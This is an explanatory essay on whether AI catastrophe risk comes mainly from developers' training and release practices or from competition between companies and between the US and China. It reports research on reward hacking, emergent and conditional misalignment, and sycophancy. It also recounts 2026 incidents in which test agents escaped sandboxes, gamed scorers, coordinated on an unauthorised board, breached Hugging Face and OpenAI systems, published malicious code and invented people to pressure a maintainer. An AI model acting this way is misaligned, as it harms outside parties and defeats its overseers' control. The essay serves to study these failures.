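# Does AI risk come mainly from how developers train and release models, or from competition between states?

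## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Frontier AI models are general-purpose computer systems that write text and software, operate other programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A handful of companies, called developers or labs, build the most capable ones: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI among others in China. Many researchers and some of the companies' chief executives think later models could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about where the danger comes from. Some blame the way developers train, test and release models. Others blame rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, because they think neither country will let its developers slow down while the other's continue.

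AI risk can mean several kinds of catastrophe, and the main source need not be the same for each. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds war between the great powers. Hasty testing makes a model more likely to escape its operators' control, but it has little to do with whether two nuclear powers fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

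The US and Chinese governments also affect AI risk, because they buy AI for their armed forces and decide who may trade in advanced chips and which safety rules bind developers. The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026). Whether China is running the same race is disputed. The two countries still agreed in September 2026 to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

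### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer's computers first adjust the weights so that the model predicts text well. They then adjust them further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards good results. Capable models often find unintended ways to collect the reward, which researchers call reward hacking.

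Then the developer tests the model. Its staff or outside evaluators give the model hard or dangerous tasks, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment it is not supposed to be able to escape. Around the same time, the company may start using the model for its own work, including writing code for the next model. This internal deployment can begin well before any customer sees the product. On release, most American developers sell access to a model that stays on servers they control, so they can monitor its use and block requests. Others publish the weights of their models, which lets anyone run these "open-weight" models and strip out their safeguards.

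Harm can start at any of these stages. For example, in July 2026 AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

### The three candidate sources

Developers' practices are the choices a company makes in training, testing and releasing a model. They include what the company rewards in training, how long it tests the model, how secure it makes the sandbox, who may use the model before release and for what, and when and how it releases the model. A developer could make these choices badly even without competitors, through inexperience, optimism or bad engineering.

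The commercial race is competition between companies for customers, investment and technical leadership. It creates danger by discouraging caution, since a rival can sell the better product during any extra month a company spends on testing.

The interstate race is competition between governments for military, economic or technical advantage through AI. It can create risk by changing what developers do, since a government that fears falling behind may drop safety rules or ask its firms to move faster. The host of Brookings' recorded discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI race* remarks that the Trump administration often describes AI as a race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies. The race can also create risks that don't depend on developers, and better testing at OpenAI would not reduce these. Rendall and colleagues describe how a race could push weaker nuclear powers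 to automate launch decisions, or make states quicker to use nuclear weapons because they fear that a rival's AI will neutralise their deterrent.

The answer matters because each source of risk calls for a different remedy. Amodei's proposals correspond to three sources of risk. To address developers' practices, he wants every developer to give outside evaluators the same access an employee has. To address the commercial race, he wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. To address competition between states, he wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed on its own to giving evaluators this access, but the rest of what he proposes requires others to act.

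### Immediate and underlying causes

Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of testing for a new model but stops after three because it hears that a rival will launch next month. The model then causes harm through a flaw that the sixth week of testing would have revealed. The shortened testing is the immediate cause of the harm, and the rival's planned launch is the underlying cause. Careless practice and competition both contributed, but in a fair amount of the public argument, people assert one cause as though it refuted the other.

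The chain of causes can be longer than that. Perhaps a law would have required eight weeks of every developer, but legislators dropped the bill for fear of losing ground to China. Rivalry between countries would then have contributed to the commercial pressure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a similar real case. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Opponents clearly used the argument, but how much it affected the bill's fate is uncertain.

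Our developer may instead have meant to stop testing at three weeks all along, and mentions the rival because that sounds better than impatience. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, allow for both possibilities when they write that an arms-race policy loosens safety either through real pressure or by giving labs a "convenient alibi". The two cases look alike from outside, but ending the race would affect them differently. A company under real pressure would test for longer, while one using the race as an excuse would have to find another. Arbel and Tokson are fairly hopeful that ending the race would improve safety. They expect ordinary commercial competition to continue without a race against China, but think that developers would then take more time over tests and safeguards, if only to avoid liability.

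### Who holds what

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in an essay for The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). They accept that the United States and China will compete, but they see no good evidence that China is sprinting to AGI. They write that American companies invoke such a sprint to justify their own race and fend off oversight at home. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right, domestic rules could address most of the problem.

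Anthropic puts more weight on competition between states. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), the company expects that a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese labs would put firms in both countries under more pressure to release models quickly without prudent safety measures, and would make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It proposes securing an American lead of 12 to 24 months, largely through tighter controls on chips. Anthropic does not quite claim that rivalry between states outweighs everything else, and it competes with the Chinese labs that the controls would hold back. Four months later, its chief executive was also warning that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom. But in a CBS interview that September, he said the hardest dilemma was that China might carry on while Western companies slowed, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic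 culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil* (2026).

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because the United States must not lose its lead. He and Anthropic both see danger in losing the race, but Anthropic adds that a close race is itself dangerous. Only that added claim competes with the view that careless practice is the main source of AI risk.

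Rendall and colleagues give the best grounds for thinking that the sources cannot be separated. They write that market competition or an arms race could encourage programmers to loosen restraints, so either could have the same effect on the model being tested. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. They note that much of the lobbying behind that story comes from the tech industry. Commercial interest would then intensify the rivalry between states, which would in turn help companies avoid regulation.

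The writers who doubt that China is racing are less independent of one another than they appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper that the Transformer article draws on, and Rendall and colleagues cite him repeatedly.

### Removing one source at a time

One way to define "mainly" is to use a counterfactual test, which means estimating how much risk would remain if one source were removed and everything else stayed the same. In the following invented example, "rivalry" means the commercial and interstate races together, and each figure is the chance of a catastrophe.

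| | With rivalry | Without rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Careless practice | 20% | 8% |
| Careful practice | 4% | 2% |

In the invented world, the risk starts at 20%. If developers become careful first, the risk falls by 16 points, and ending the rivalry afterwards removes only 2 more, so developers' practice looks like nearly the whole problem. If the rivalry ends first, the risk falls by 12 points and careful practice then removes 6, so rivalry looks twice as important as practice. The two calculations differ only in which cause is removed first.

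This happens because each source makes the other worse. From the floor of 2%, carelessness alone adds 6 points and rivalry alone adds 2. Together they add 18. The remaining 10 points exist only while both are present, and whichever source goes first gets the credit for them. Averaging over the two orders splits those 10 points evenly and gives 11 to practice and 7 to rivalry. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It is a reasonable convention for sharing out blame, but it is less use to a government, which needs to know what it can actually remove and what will still be in place when it does. (With all three sources kept apart there would be eight figures and six possible orders.)

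A worse difficulty is that the table treats practice and rivalry as if each could change without affecting the other. If rivalry makes developers careless, ending it would also make some of them careful, and the risk would fall below 8%, towards 2%. The 4% figure may be too low, because it depends on developers staying careful under full rivalry, and a careful company may not last long if its customers leave for a careless one. So the counterfactual test cannot settle the question until someone has worked out how much of the carelessness rivalry causes.

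People also mean different things by "no rivalry". Anthropic would ease the rivalry through a lead too large for China to threaten, whereas Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke would ease it through cooperation. These two outcomes could carry quite different risks.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the hazard

The careful company faces what game theory calls the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept quiet. In a version with two developers, each chooses between care and hurry. Each scores 3 if both take care and 1 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it scores 4 and the careful one scores 0. Hurrying therefore raises a developer's score whatever its rival does, from 3 to 4 if the rival is careful and from 0 to 1 if the rival hurries. So both hurry and score 1, when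 both could have scored 3.

The best strategy depends on how those outcomes rank. If a hurried victory would probably ruin the winner as well, the 4 might really be a 2. Each player then does best to be careful as long as the other is, so they mostly need confidence in each other. The players can be two companies or two governments. A government can impose a common rule on the companies under it, such as a fine that makes hurrying unprofitable, but no one has the same power over governments. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to achieve outside the sovereign state.

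The other tool is the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard is *h* every month, the chance of getting through *T* months without a catastrophe is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Over two years, a hazard of 1% a month gives a 21% chance of catastrophe, and half that hazard gives 11%. But if slowing down halves the monthly hazard and also stretches the dangerous period from two years to four, the chance of catastrophe is still 21%.

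A slowdown therefore helps only if people use the extra time well. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. He now believes that current models give researchers so much to study that a year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the risk.

### What can count as evidence

Nobody can observe the four cells of that table, because there is only one world and the catastrophe has not happened in it. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some kinds of evidence suit one part of the question better than another.

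When a test goes wrong, investigators can often establish the immediate causes, such as what the model did, which barrier failed and who chose that barrier. It is much harder to learn from computer logs why the company settled for a weak one. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. One firm's sloppiness is therefore a poor explanation, but the cause could be either competitive pressure on all the firms or merely a training method they share.

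A company's decisions are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it states, particularly when it gives up revenue. Transformer repeats a New Yorker account that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that his company needed billions of dollars of public money because an "AGI Manhattan Project" was already under way in China. One of those officials came to regard the claim as a sales pitch. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which had its own interest in the matter, was also suspicious of an American company's motives. When Amodei called for a slower pace, it described the move as a way "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

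The order of events can rule out a cause. If a company cut its testing before anyone expected a rival, the rival was not the reason. It is harder to show from timing that one event caused another. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model four months after OpenAI's o1 had demonstrated a new way of making models reason, and Arbel and Tokson infer that o1 gave competitors a confirmed target. This is plausible, but DeepSeek may already have made substantial progress before o1 came out. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that researchers had speculated about the method for years.

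Unlike historians, experimenters can change one condition at a time, for instance by having volunteers play a race game with and without a rival. This isolates the rival's effect on volunteers playing for small sums, but defence ministries and company boards with billions at stake may behave differently.

Formal models are the only method that can cover every combination of conditions, because a modeller can remove competition between states and rerun the calculation. The results depend on the payoffs, hazards and player responses the modeller chose. A good model can show that a mechanism is possible and which assumption it depends on, but estimating the size of the real-world effect requires data from outside the model.

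## How training and release decisions create danger

A developer's first risky decision is what to reward in reinforcement learning, because the score only approximates what the developer wants. If a programming task counts as solved once the program passes its tests, a program that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same reward as one that solves it, and training makes the model more likely to write both kinds.

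A model that cheats at programming is mostly a nuisance on its own. The bigger worry is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit learned in training, such as cheating, makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny of Redwood Research tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to subvert oversight and reason about harmful goals. They trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to expect wrong answers. An honest program therefore failed, and the model could score only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The instructions hinted at how to cheat.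 In the runs where the model learned to do so, it was cheating nearly every time by the end of training.

The researchers then tested for misbehaviour outside programming. In one test, the model learned that a system able to detect misalignment was about to be deployed, and it had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, it was a trading assistant whose role would grow if one more human manager were found to have broken securities rules, and it could invent a violation. An automated auditor also put the model through 101 scenarios and graded it on eight kinds of bad conduct, including deceiving the user and helping with clearly harmful requests. The researchers averaged all ten measures into a single score, where higher is worse. Across five training runs, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs in which the model never learned to cheat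 showed no comparable rise in misalignment.

Jose and Stastny repeated the training with a short addition to the instructions, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score ended up very close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to keep the model from generalizing from cheating to other bad behavior by telling it that cheating is allowed in this case.

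A second remedy backfired. Before the programming tasks began, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers because it exposes weak tests they can then fix. The model then expressed this view even under hostile questioning. But after the programming tasks it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs, so its best run was worse than the worst run without the documents. These were the most misaligned models in the study, yet a developer who only asked them about cheating would have got a reassuring answer.

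All of this evidence comes from one model and one small set of tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the Anthropic result on four other open models. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When the instructions described the cheats, all four models learned to use them, but wider misalignment appeared inconsistently. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed. In a variant that taught the cheats through documents, one run of a much smaller model framed its colleague in 65% of trials. Jose and Stastny add that the AISI team saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The mechanism therefore looks real, but nobody can yet predict how strongly a given model will show it or which remedy will work.

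Developers can lower the danger at this stage fairly cheaply by repairing tasks so that cheating earns no reward and by choosing better examples. The experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) added a small amount of data meant to reinforce good conduct to an otherwise ordinary training mix. The resulting model beat a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computing, on 44 of 53 evaluations of behavior such as deception and reward hacking. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The cost of computing is therefore a weak reason for a developer to skip this kind of work.

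### What a clean test result is worth

Developers test a model to find out what training has produced, but the tests can miss misaligned behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and programs with undisclosed security flaws. Even when the flawed programs made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 25% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as Python code, which made the questions look more like the flawed examples. In a related experiment, models trained on flawed programs could still misbehave in this way after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

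Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. A phrase that resembled the inoculating sentence could trigger the bad behaviour, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but persisted when the training was closer to what companies probably do.

These set-ups are artificial, and no developer would deliberately train a product on so many flawed programs. But a very large training set is likely to contain some bad examples, and Dubiński and colleagues found the problem in mixtures with only 5% insecure code. The safer choice is to include test questions that resemble the training material, and to treat a pass on the standard questions as weak evidence of safety. The extra testing will sometimes delay a product.

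### The attack on Hugging Face

Testing a model's hacking skill is itself dangerous, because the tester has to ask the model to attack something. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wanted to learn what its models could do so it could choose the right safeguards for release. It tested the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have.

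OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task, and intended them to work alone. The main outside account of what happened is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

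METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit did not give them access. They had already worked out the flags another way, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs that might reveal how it scored flags. This was unnecessary because OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags and would have accepted the ones they already had.

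This was the same kind of reward hacking that Jose and Stastny produced on purpose, but on a far larger scale. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, as training went on, the model more often probed its surroundings and messaged other copies of itself without permission. Training had reinforced the probing, which the company thinks may have contributed to what happened in July.

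METR reports that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined in.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). During training, an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the agents' message board. Their repairs accidentally wiped it, testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two a day later.

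The most damaging decision was probably OpenAI's choice not to run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and the company already used it on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

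Since then OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its test systems, pausing some training while it did so. It now requires the monitoring software whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models, uses tools in training or testing. It is also changing what it rewards, with scoring programs that credit a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

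Parts of this story have had no independent check. METR's report came from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. METR had already published close equivalents of six, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they disclosed any important redactions. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards worked. The only source on those points is OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that tools it already owned would have caught the problem.

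### Similar failures elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it was using. In the most serious case, a model got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it.

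Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. This is partly fair, but Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three uncontrolled incidents.

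AISI had a similar failure in the same month, although it has no product to sell. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of harm.

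| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Meant to be off, left on by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Usual safeguards | Reduced | Misuse filters and monitoring off | Developers' hacking filters off |
| Fault in the test | Many tasks were impossible | Instructions wrongly said the model was offline | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
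| Timing | Internet access from 26 May, full investigation from 19 July | Earliest incident in April, discovery on 24 July | Began 25 July, discovery on 28 July |

In each case, nobody had set up monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The faulty tasks also matter, since an agent with no permitted way to succeed can only try forbidden ones. But they do not explain everything, because in some of AISI's runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

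The companies took longer to detect the incidents than to disclose them. Anthropic published six days after finding its incidents, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement a day after making the connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions themselves.

These failures also show a risk in the popular remedy of outside evaluation. Two of the three occurred in test environments that outside evaluators ran. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators should make it harder for a developer to overlook or hide bad results, but it would also add places where powerful models run with their safeguards off. Each of these places needs isolation and monitoring at least as good as the developer's own, and the evidence from 2026 suggests they should be better.

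### Internal use and release

OpenAI never planned to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a safety rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered it. The strongest protections applied to the products, and the unreleased model ran without them. AISI also concludes from its own case that harm can come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people misusing public models.

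Another danger of internal use is that an unreleased model may be able to reach the company's own code, passwords and computers. Between 13 and 19 July, the agents that had attacked Hugging Face turned to OpenAI's internal network and gained full control of one of its research clusters. A developer can lower this danger by limiting what such a model can reach and monitoring everything it does. OpenAI now extends its monitoring to any work in which its Astra-class models, the generation after GPT-5.6, use tools.

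An older and much milder case shows how decisions about training and testing affect a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a small change in the model's manner reached many of them at once.

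OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces a model's sycophancy to an update that combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

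OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the new version's sycophancy because none of them measured it. The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the figures over the testers and released it, a decision it soon afterwards described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's decisions to keep monitoring the model after launch and to keep it on its own servers limited the damage. They allowed OpenAI to change the model's instructions on the Sunday after launch and begin restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. OpenAI promised to treat this kind of behaviour as grounds for blocking future launches, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

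### Whether a rival was needed

None of the explanations for these failures involves a foreign competitor. OpenAI left its monitor off, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about a network connection, and a reward signal favoured flattery. All of this could happen without competition between states.

However, the companies' reports contain little evidence of whether their staff were in a hurry, or why. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests within days of an outage that it did not fully understand. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Pressure from rivals would explain both, but so would overconfidence or a shortage of staff. The GPT-4o update comes closest to showing a commercial motive, since a company that depends on its users has a reason to reward responses that please them. A monopolist would also want to please its users, but it might have been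 more willing to delay the update while someone looked into the testers' doubts.

These incidents also fall far short of a catastrophe. The damage was modest, and the agents were trying to do well in tests. Anthropic saw no sign that the models in its own cases were pursuing goals of their own. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. The damage so far doesn't justify that judgement, so it has to be based on what later models will be able to do.

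The absence of disaster does not prove much either. If the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases count as five incidents, and each had a 45% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that none did would still be about 5% (0.55⁵). Hardly anyone would put the risk that high, and these incidents give no reason to, but five are too few to rule it out with much confidence. They are much better evidence about how well organisations contain their agents.

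AISI is the closest example here to a developer without rivals, and it made some of the same mistakes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. The comparison is imperfect because AISI did not train the models, so their persistence and readiness to deceive came from companies that do compete. AISI also has to keep up with new models at whatever pace those companies produce them.

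Alignment would remain a technical problem even if competition ended. About ten years ago, OpenAI gave an example of reward hacking in which an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course. The score its designers had written did not quite match what they wanted, and the agent learned to exploit the difference. Jose and Stastny produced much worse behaviour using 103 programming problems, and they had no product to ship. A developer with no competitors would still have to write scores, and would not know whether a model passed a test because it was well behaved or because the questions missed whatever triggers its bad behaviour.

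A developer without rivals could keep a model isolated until it understood why the model cheated, or choose not to build such a persistent model. How much this would improve safety depends on whether the developer used the extra time. Preventing some of the 2026 failures would have required new research, because nobody knows how to train a capable model that reliably doesn't tamper with the scorer. Others could have been prevented with an afternoon's work, such as checking whether a test machine could reach the internet. Rivalry may explain why a busy company skips such simple precautions, but AISI, a government institute, also skipped some of them.

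## Whether competition makes companies less careful

Developers often say they would take more time over safety if their rivals did the same. This claim serves their interests, so it should be checked against what they did when caution hurt their business. Some people go further and claim that no company can slow down unless its rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026. The weaker claim that companies slow down less than they would without rivals is more plausible but much harder to test.

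### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the original 2023 version, the company had to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer), regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) blames a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

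An appendix describes when Anthropic will still wait, whether because of its rivals or despite them. It mostly covers "highly capable" models, which in February meant those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
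| All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close behind and careless | Nothing specific |

The last row is an inference from what the appendix leaves out, and it describes the case that worries people most. Anthropic partly filled the gap in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. But a promise to consider pausing is weak, and Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

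So competition changed what Anthropic was willing to promise, but it is less clear whether it changed how carefully the company behaves. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it feared that careless rivals would overtake it during a pause, a situation it admits "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic also had a reason to change its policy that had little to do with rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among the company's justifications. A monopolist with the same policy would have had the same incentive. The new version also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and the report must cover any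 unreleased model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Anthropic's reason for publishing a roadmap of safety goals, given in a less prominent passage, may be better evidence of everyday pressure. The company says work on these goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This describes safety work competing with other work for staff and money inside the company, which could make a developer less careful even if nobody decides to drop a safeguard.

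OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, promising a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). It also wrote in the revision that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately singled out this line.

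OpenAI set conditions for loosening its safeguards in response to competition. According to All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not substantially raise the overall risk of severe harm. These limits are meaningful, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The public announcement is probably the most useful, since outsiders would at least learn that the company had loosened its safeguards.

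The framework's competitor clause may not last. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's main promise to delay lapses as soon as Anthropic believes it has lost its lead, even if the rival that caught up is being careful and has released nothing. Anthropic would then have to rely on the second row of the table, which requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor is safe. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case it is in.

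### What the people inside say

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading American developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, according to Fortune (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

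Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the signatories' central claim that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They expect this acceleration once AI automates AI research. In a passage that software developer Simon Willison reproduces, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

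These people know how their companies make decisions, so their testimony has some weight. However, the sentence about pressure covers companies and countries together, without indicating which matters more. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The companies' endorsements don't show that the pressure is real, because a company looking for an excuse would also want to sign such a statement.

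Amodei's warning that September about commercial incentives, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is slightly better evidence than the letter because it came with a promise that Anthropic would open itself to outside evaluators. But that was the easiest of his three proposals for a single company to carry out.

Outside experts share the general worry. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the highest expected severity among 24 risks, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion of financial damage, which is a much lower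 threshold.

The survey doesn't show how much of this comes from companies, because its definition covers competition by "AI developers or state-like actors". The experts thought the danger was manageable. With practical countermeasures in place, they no longer gave competitive dynamics more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, but they still gave dangerous capabilities, which had tied with it for severity, more than 10%. These are judgements, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calibrate them against.

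### The pauses of 2026

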